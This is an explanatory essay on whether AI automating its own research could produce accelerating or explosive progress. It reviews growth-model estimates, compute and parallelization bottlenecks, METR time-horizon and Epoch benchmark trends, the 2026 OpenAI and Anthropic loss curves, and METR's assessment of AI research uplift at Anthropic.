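The 23 months are the sum of the series 3 + 2.6 + 2.3 + …, which equals 3/(1 − 0.87). For comparison, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2 about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is between nine and ten doublings in seven years, so over ten doublings the fading loop does no better than past progress.

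The fading loop is faster than ordinary progress at first. Researchers usually estimate that algorithmic progress brings a threefold gain each year, and at that rate five doublings take about 38 months. The fading loop completes them in 24, so someone living through those two years could easily mistake them for the start of an explosion.

No real process reaches the infinite point, so the equation must stop describing real progress by the blow-up date at the latest. In the r = 1.2 case, the equation has software efficiency doubling in less than an hour by the 57th doubling, from a level already about 70 million billion times its starting value. Real software cannot keep improving like this, because every task needs some minimum amount of calculation and experiments take time to run.

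The date also depends on the individual values of β and λ, not just on r. With β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last and the series adds up to 45 months. These values are also more believable. With β = 1, an r of 1.2 requires λ to be 1.2, meaning that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which economists normally assume is impossible.

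### What the estimates of r are worth

If research effort and software efficiency have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubled every eight months while effort doubled every twelve, r would be 1.5.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this method in the 2025 Forethought study of a software-only explosion. They compared how fast efficiency had doubled in several areas of AI with how fast research inputs had grown, and got values of r from 1 to 4, with no central estimate. In a follow-up the same year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden gave a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, based mainly on evidence from computer vision.

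*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents these alongside estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues, who studied chess programs, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | What it covers | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
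| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most central estimates of r are above 1, but most of their ranges include 1, and the underlying data are poor. Counts of staff or published papers measure research effort only roughly, and they miss ideas from elsewhere. The transformer, for example, uses a shortcut connection that researchers had developed for image recognition. If university research has grown more slowly than company payrolls, then total effort has too, and the true r is higher than estimated.

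Eth and Davidson also relied on training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the efficiency of inference (running a trained model). Tadepalli therefore relies mostly on the fall in inference compute that models need to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. But this evidence comes from a few models over a short period, and published rates of efficiency progress differ about tenfold.

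All these estimates predate November 2026, when OpenAI published pretraining losses that had fallen much faster since the start of the year. Faster progress raises r only if effort has not grown to match. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had risen a hundredfold in six months, so effort may have grown a great deal.

A bigger worry is how far the equation has to be extrapolated. Economists built it for countries whose research effort grows by a few per cent a year. In AI companies, staff numbers have been doubling or tripling. After automation, research effort might grow a thousandfold in little over a year, and nobody has observed growth that fast.

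### Efficiency is not enough by itself

In the standard equation, enough weak researchers are equal to one brilliant researcher. Tadepalli, of the research institute GovAI, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

His own model splits research into many tasks, all of which are necessary. Greater capability lets AI do a larger share of the tasks, and greater efficiency gets more work out of each chip on the tasks that AI can already do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do hold research back. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread across more and more tasks. An explosion needs a return above 1 on both capability and efficiency.

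Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that the longest horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the research work that people still do. He attributes just under half of the growth in horizons to software and the rest to more computation.

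The resulting return on capability is 3.45, far above the threshold, though its range runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The return on efficiency is 1.07, as shown in the table. When Tadepalli drew random values from the plausible range of every input, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. A more robust finding is that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of draws.

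The capability estimate assumes that research tasks differ mainly in length. A system that can do every eight-hour task in METR's tests may still be unable to choose the right experiment, a decision that might take a researcher ten minutes. If such judgements make up much of the remaining human work, people will limit the speed of research for longer than the time horizons imply.

### Experiments need hardware as well as ideas

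The derivation above also assumes that research effort consists only of researchers. But AI research uses a lot of computation too, because most ideas fail and the only way to find out which ones work is to train a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10 per cent to final training runs. If a million AI researchers have to share the same chips for their experiments, most of them may spend their time waiting.

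How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe the possibilities with a production function, a formula for how much output a mix of inputs gives. For research effort F made from experimental compute K and labour L, a common choice is

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).) Suppose the two weights are equal, compute stays fixed, and automation multiplies the labour.

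| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58, labour easily replaces compute | 35 times | About 320,000 times |
| 1, the middle case | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5, labour replaces compute poorly | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0, labour cannot replace compute | No gain | No gain |

When σ is above 1, effort eventually rises in proportion to labour, and the condition for an explosion is still that r exceeds 1. When σ is exactly 1, the condition is that r × (1−γ) exceeds 1, where 1−γ is labour's weight. Another estimate in the same paper by Cunningham and colleagues is that salaries have made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour's weight is also a third, r has to exceed 3, and none of the central values in the table of estimates is that high.

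When σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, and in that case human researchers alone could have caused one. Even without an explosion, the ceiling can be high enough to allow a dramatic speed-up. At σ = 0.5, for example, a weight of one tenth on compute, instead of one half, would put the ceiling at ten times today's effort.

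Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. The companies responded by buying so much of it that its share of their spending rose, as one would expect if computation can stand in for researchers. This version of the calculation gives σ = 2.58.

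But frontier models also grew, so a realistic test of a new idea needed more computation each year. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation, counting how many experiments near the size of the latest model each company could afford. The price of one such experiment rose faster than salaries, yet the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, as buyers do when they can't replace what has become more expensive. This version gives σ = −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

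The two versions give opposite answers from the same 27 data points, each covering one company in one year. Choosing between them requires a judgement about how AI research works, which can't be settled with these data. Some of the data are also guesses, because Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which the second version is supposed to track. They acknowledge that the second version's result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The higher estimate is also uncertain, since a different way of pricing computation lowers it to 0.89, slightly below the threshold.

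Small experiments could ease the bottleneck. If a test at a thousandth of the full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. In the Whitfill and Wu model, a one-off gain of this kind raises the level of research effort but doesn't change the condition for an explosion. The condition would change only if AI kept getting better at learning from small tests.

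Some evidence suggests that small tests miss much of the benefit of new methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that improvements in pretraining methods have brought gains of about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the best new methods help only in ever larger training runs, software progress on a fixed stock of chips will stall, even with unlimited researchers. A less discouraging explanation is that developers may have looked for methods that suited larger runs because they knew they would soon have more chips. They might have found other methods if their stock of chips had been fixed.

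More statistics on past spending probably won't settle any of this, and several researchers have called for direct experiments. AI companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computation and see how much progress each team makes. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead of human staff. Their cheapest option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

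### A million researchers at once

Besides chips, researchers could also end up waiting for earlier improvements to be finished. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that the standard equation allows arbitrarily fast progress if R is large enough, because λ makes extra researchers less useful but never useless. Yet no number of engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they can build on it.

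AI research has the same difficulty. The steps in a training run depend on earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make any one run much shorter. The researchers also need a way to learn from each other's results, and they need different plans, which copies of one model are unlikely to have. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

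He adds to the growth model a limit on how much research effort current tools can use at once. For example, software that coordinates teams of agents raises this limit, and so would a reliable simulator that let researchers test many changes in parallel. If the limit rises as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual condition on r still applies. If it rises more slowly than the supply but faster than the technology improves, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it only keeps pace with the technology, automation may raise the growth rate only once.

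So an r above 1 is necessary in Trammell's model but no longer sufficient. Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises. AI researchers are probably much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share complete records of their work. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. To find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, he suggests giving ever larger groups of agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more cheaply.

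### The 2026 economic model

Cunningham and eight other economists combined most of these considerations in a paper whose current version dates from September 2026. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing hardware, setting aside the disputed term "recursive self-improvement".

Their answer is a chain of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1 per cent. The loop accelerates if the product of three of them exceeds 1:

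(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better software) > 1

The paper puts the return to research, r, at 1, because software efficiency, research staff and experimental compute have all roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines scores on many benchmarks. Doubling software efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points, if better software counts for as much as extra training compute. The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which requires about 15 per cent more research productivity for each point.

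When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and staff at Anthropic have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. That works out to an observed gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the loop appears to fall short of the threshold.

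This is a useful first attempt, but the margin is small. If r is 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for language models, the threshold drops to about 8 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent, and the feedback loop speeds up. The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which AI went from writing snippets of code to running experiments, and the latest points on the index have probably been worth more than the early ones. In a METR note (2026), two of the people who wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

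The model also allows for growth spurts, in which the loop passes the threshold and then falls back. Suppose training a system involves two stages that each use half of the computation, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that stage eventually needed no computation, the total would only halve. Some gains also have a ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast.

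Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, suggest that agents will first improve prompts and the software around a finished model, because these changes are cheap to test and agents can try thousands of variations. Pretraining is harder to improve because it is expensive to learn whether a change will work at full scale, and choosing good changes may take deep thought. An early burst of progress from agents could therefore come from the easiest improvements and be a poor guide to how the feedback loop will behave afterwards.

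A feedback loop could also speed up AI research but not other fields, where progress depends on data that nobody has collected. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though they add that a narrow system might discover a much better general method of learning.

### Loops through chips

So far we have assumed a fixed amount of hardware. AI can also help design better chips and produce more of them, and both would give the software loop more computing power.

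| Loop | What AI improves | Rough time for one round | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and code | Days to months | Harder ideas, scarce experiments, and the least calculation a task can need |
| Chip design | Work done by each chip | A year or more | Testing and manufacturing each design, and eventually physics |
| Chip production | Number of chips | Several years for a new factory | Machinery, electricity, money and local consent |

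The software loop is the fastest because engineers can use better software straight away, whereas a better chip design has to be manufactured first. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent built on a language model, found improvements that cut the training time of the company's language models by 1 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that the software loop might take a few months and the others five to 20 years.

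The slower loops have more room to grow. Software on fixed chips must eventually approach the best possible program for those chips, but the world can keep building factories and power stations for a long time. The slower loops also relieve the compute bottleneck, since more chips allow more experiments. A software loop that fades after two years could speed up again each time a new generation of chips arrives.

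Money connects the loops because more capable AI earns more, and its owners can spend the earnings on chips, data and experiments. The model of Cunningham and colleagues adds together the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops. If the software loop has a strength of 0.7 and the economic loops have a combined strength of 0.4 (invented figures), the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates, although neither would be enough alone.

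*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a combination. With software research fully automated and 5 per cent of the work automated in other sectors, the model reached infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as tasks were automated fast enough. The six years are no more a literal forecast than the 23 months above, but strikingly little automation was needed outside software.

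The loop through money already operates in part. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but Cunningham and colleagues note that investors who expect future returns fund most of the leading AI companies' spending, while current revenue covers much less. If revenue falls short of those expectations, spending could slow long before technical progress does. Data centres are also getting harder to build in some places. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 projects in the United States.

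## Whether progress has recently jumped or bent upward

If any of these loops is already running strongly, AI should be improving faster than it did a few years ago. On several measures it is, but faster progress can have other causes, and its first months look much the same whatever happens next. In an invented example, if the best score on a test rose 10 points a year for years and then 20 in a single year, that one rise wouldn't show whether the faster pace would continue.

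| Path | Total gain after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Model it would favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time jump of 10 points, then the old pace | 20 | 30 | 40 | General systems that improve by steps, unless the jump is very large |
| Steeper line, 20 points every year | 20 | 40 | 60 | General systems that improve by steps, with a new source of gains |
| Steepening curve, yearly gains of 20, 30 and 45 | 20 | 50 | 95 | AI that improves AI |

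Nobody could tell these paths apart after one year. Even later, the paths would match the models only loosely, because a self-improvement loop that will fade also produces a steeper line at first, and rapidly growing budgets can bend a curve upward even if AI contributes nothing. Many specialised systems would produce separate breaks in different fields and years.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known public measure is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in programming and AI research, that a computer can mark. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. A three-second task asks which of four files is a shell script, and an eight-hour one asks for a much faster version of a program that tests trading strategies. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks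 against the clock. Each AI agent then tried every task about eight times, and the team fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success at a task that takes people time t, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming one half, so p is 50 per cent when t equals h. The 80 per cent horizons of these systems were four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons. A system with a one-hour 50 per cent horizon would therefore complete 12-minute tasks about 80 per cent of the time and five-hour tasks about 20 per cent of the time.

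Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. They doubled about every seven months over that period (207 days, 95 per cent confidence interval 166 to 240), though o3 was already above the trend line. METR revised its tasks in January 2026 and found a faster trend, with horizons doubling about every four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about every three months for those from 2025 alone. The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates the new pace at roughly tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold.

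Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives 14 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months later. METR reported only a lower bound, of 16 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Some of that leap is probably noise. At 80 per cent reliability, Opus 4.6 managed tasks of only about an hour. A reader commenting on *METR Time Horizons* found that this result lay on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. Some METR staff also suspected that noise had inflated the recent figures for 50 per cent reliability.

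*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), an update from METR, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

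### Why long tasks are hard to measure

Extending the scale to longer tasks is expensive. If an expert costs $100 an hour, three attempts at each of fifty 100-hour tasks would cost $1.5 million, and some of the experts would fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind METR's original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. Todd estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at about 40 hours from its score on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, but the longest task in METR's set took 30 hours. When an agent solves nearly every task, the point where its fitted success rate falls to 50% lies beyond the data, and its position depends mostly on the formula used to fit the curve.

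The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for failed attempts and for tasks that few or no people had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. Individual horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The data could not rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short and horizons have grown faster than METR reports.

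The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Models crossed the easier range in about 2023 and 2024, so part of the apparent acceleration in those years may be due to the uneven scale. This can't explain the fast growth since then, on tasks of several hours.

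A contest with no maximum score avoids the ceiling. METR (2026) relied mainly on such a contest, in which the task was to speed up the training of a small language model, when it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on checkable work. But nobody has a good way to convert such a result into hours of human work, so it doesn't extend the time-horizon curve.

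### The break in 2024, and perhaps another

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The paper fitted each curve to the earlier data and then checked how well it predicted the next six months.

Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best described three of the measures: Epoch's own index, a mathematics index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, on which steady doubling is a straight line. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so the test is strong evidence against an unchanged pace but can't rule out continued acceleration.

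The remaining measure, a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to write a working program without outside tools, a setting developers have not trained for. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. Still, the acceleration on the other measures was in mathematics and programming, where computers can mark the answers, and progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

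Reinforcement learning on such tasks probably caused most of the faster growth. Developers had been using little of their computing power for this kind of training, so they could increase it very quickly until it took a large share. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. Horizons would then be about ten times longer than on the old trend and would stay about two years ahead of it, so the steeper line would have been a jump spread over two years.

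The forum writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that the 2024 break in Epoch's index came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no similar break until late 2025, when their pace of improvement also roughly doubled. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR found a similar acceleration in its assessment of Anthropic but considered the cause uncertain. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning at different times. Many people credited AI coding agents instead, but these were too weak to explain OpenAI's break a year earlier.

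Anthropic's scores also fit a jump combined with a steeper slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) drew a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, and found that it matched the published points quite well. The chart has so few models that the choice of which to include can make a bend look like a jump.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves

In November 2026, Pachocki released OpenAI's pretraining losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5, partly to propose loss as a basis for shared safety limits. The models were all tested on one fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over all tokens.

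| Period | Fall in loss per year | Rise per year in the typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to February 2026 | About 0.022 | About 2 per cent |
| Since February 2026 | About 0.156 | About 17 per cent |

At the later rate, nine months bring as much improvement as five years did before. The slopes come from Cotra and Denain, who left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit. Because the two lines meet at the break, the fit can't show whether loss jumped there or only began to fall faster.

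The break in the trend is more certain than the ratio between the slopes before and after it. METR now puts that ratio at about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the figures may not allow for OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change came in 2024, so it can't have caused a break in 2026. But if the new tokenizer makes longer tokens, each is harder to predict, and the comparison would hide some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerate the ratio.

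Loss measured on a sample of code may also overstate general progress. Raschka expects some future gains to come from choosing how much code to put into the training data, and more code would lower this loss without making the model better at reading contracts. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges the sample is small.

Anthropic followed on 4 December with its own loss curve, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The curve also seems to show a break, but a less distinct one. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, and that the contrast is smaller partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different test data, so the levels and slopes of their curves are not directly comparable.

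### A backlog, bigger runs or help from AI

The least dramatic explanation is that OpenAI was catching up after its earlier flat stretch. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of ordinary research at once. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, in similar terms. Meanwhile, the company's computing power had outgrown its training runs, so it could do several larger runs in quick succession. gw presents this account as an unproven baseline that other explanations have to beat.

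The loss figures fit this account in two ways. First, GPT-5.5, from 2026, scored about the same as GPT-4.5, a much larger model from February 2025, so part of the fall after the break only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached with the larger model. Second, the total fall since GPT-3.5 averages roughly 0.045 a year, about twice the old rate but less than a third of the new one. A company working through a backlog should eventually slow to about that average.

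Larger training runs could produce a similar break without any backlog of ideas. Todd notes that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that the model is about five times as large. On Anthropic's own index, Mythos brought six months of progress in two months, but a company can't make its models five times larger every two months. Todd thinks the most likely explanation for the jump is a one-off increase in size like this, or chance.

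Help from AI explains the start of OpenAI's break less well than it explains what followed. gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. The models released around the break therefore depended mostly on research from 2025, when agents were much less capable. Later models could have benefited from better agents, and in that case AI help should have lowered Anthropic's loss too.

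The explanations can also overlap, because a company whose researchers get faster has a reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. When Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accounts for such purchases, AI's own share of Anthropic's speed-up falls below half.

Several kinds of data would help to separate these causes:

- Raschka wants the same losses plotted against training compute instead of date. If the 2026 models lie on the scaling curve of the earlier ones, bigger runs explain the break. If they lie below it, OpenAI found better methods.
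- A dated record of when researchers found each of those methods, and how much AI contributed, would distinguish a backlog from AI-assisted research.
- Tests of several companies' models on the same unseen text, including text other than code, would show whether the break is general.
- The next few models matter most. A backlog runs out, while a strong feedback loop should make loss fall at least as fast as it does now.

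A company could also test which changes mattered by retraining small models with old and new methods and data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) did this with public methods, combining the model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the training data of each year. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. OpenAI could do the same with its methods from before and after February 2026. However, tests on small models can miss methods that work only at large scale, and they would not show whether a person or an AI had found each improvement.

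### Why the measures disagree

Neither Epoch's index nor METR's new capability index broke upward when OpenAI's loss did. One reason is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A 22-point gap on Epoch's index corresponds to about five doublings of software efficiency, using Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 4.5 points per doubling.

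A METR note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, offers a possible explanation for the mismatch. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use output tokens, the text they produce while working on a problem. A model that uses a long chain of reasoning well can solve more problems without being a better predictor. Models can write at length on both indices, so this skill raises their scores. OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much of their strength came from each source.

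On this account, the capability of OpenAI's models could have risen steadily while the source of the gains changed. From 2024 the gains would have come mainly from longer and better reasoning, while loss barely moved. In 2026 more would have come from pretraining, perhaps as the easy gains from reasoning ran out. This would bend the loss curve sharply without bending the index. METR presents this as a hypothesis, which could be tested by comparing successive models while limiting them all to the same amount of written reasoning.

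The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that no capability scale has equal intervals, so a straight line on one could be a curve on another. It adds that Epoch's index and METR's horizon may share an artefact, which would make their agreement about 2024 weaker evidence than it seems.

A single score also hides differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. A high score doesn't guarantee reliable work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own offices. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two lead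 its index.

### Counting discoveries

Counting discoveries that people wanted anyway is one way to avoid the problems with tests, because records of discoveries have no maximum score and nobody designed them to suit AI. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026) used public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models had raised the rate. The study dates from August 2026, before the largest burst of AI discoveries in mathematics, which included the Navier–Stokes solution, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

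That burst is clearly a jump in output, but it is much weaker evidence of a jump in ability. OpenAI published its October results on a single day, so the timing partly reflects when the company chose to attempt the problems and publish the results. Its models may also have improved gradually until many open problems came within reach at once, just as aeroplanes improved gradually until they could cross the Atlantic. A better test would give each new model the same list of unsolved problems and the same budget, and count how many it solves.

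## How much AI now speeds up AI research

Benchmark scores and loss curves measure how fast AI is improving, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from AI itself rather than from extra chips, new staff or luck. Measuring that requires a company's internal records. Anthropic gave METR access to some of its records for eleven weeks in 2026, which led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

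People often confuse uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a researcher's work, with the increase in the pace of AI progress. The pace normally rises by much less, because a researcher who works ten times faster still has to wait for chips to run the experiments, and because models also improve just by getting bigger. For example, a company with an uplift of ten might make progress only twice as fast.

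### METR's findings at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on its estimate from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free to analyse the data. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team didn't test any unreleased models or ask to.

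Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Some members disagreed, and METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate.

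That interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison.

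METR then guessed that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and thought other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Computing power could still have contributed, because a company also needs chips for its experiments. Tadepalli's estimate allows for purchases of research compute and puts AI's share of Anthropic's speed-up below half, which is hard to reconcile with 80 per cent. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

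The interviews explain how AI could be having such an effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. In this example AI is helping people do research, but METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers did describe "signs of life".

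### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR quotes the company's explanation that the details could speed up other developers. The report includes a table of what the team saw but could not describe. Bot Mutiny lists these items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

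These gaps affect METR's two main conclusions differently. Anyone can check the rise in benchmark scores against the published chart. But nearly everything that would help a reader judge the 80 per cent figure is missing, so for now it is the opinion of a few well-informed people. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, a finding that Lorica (2026) considers significant in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. That finding is also only informed opinion for now, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

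Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much.

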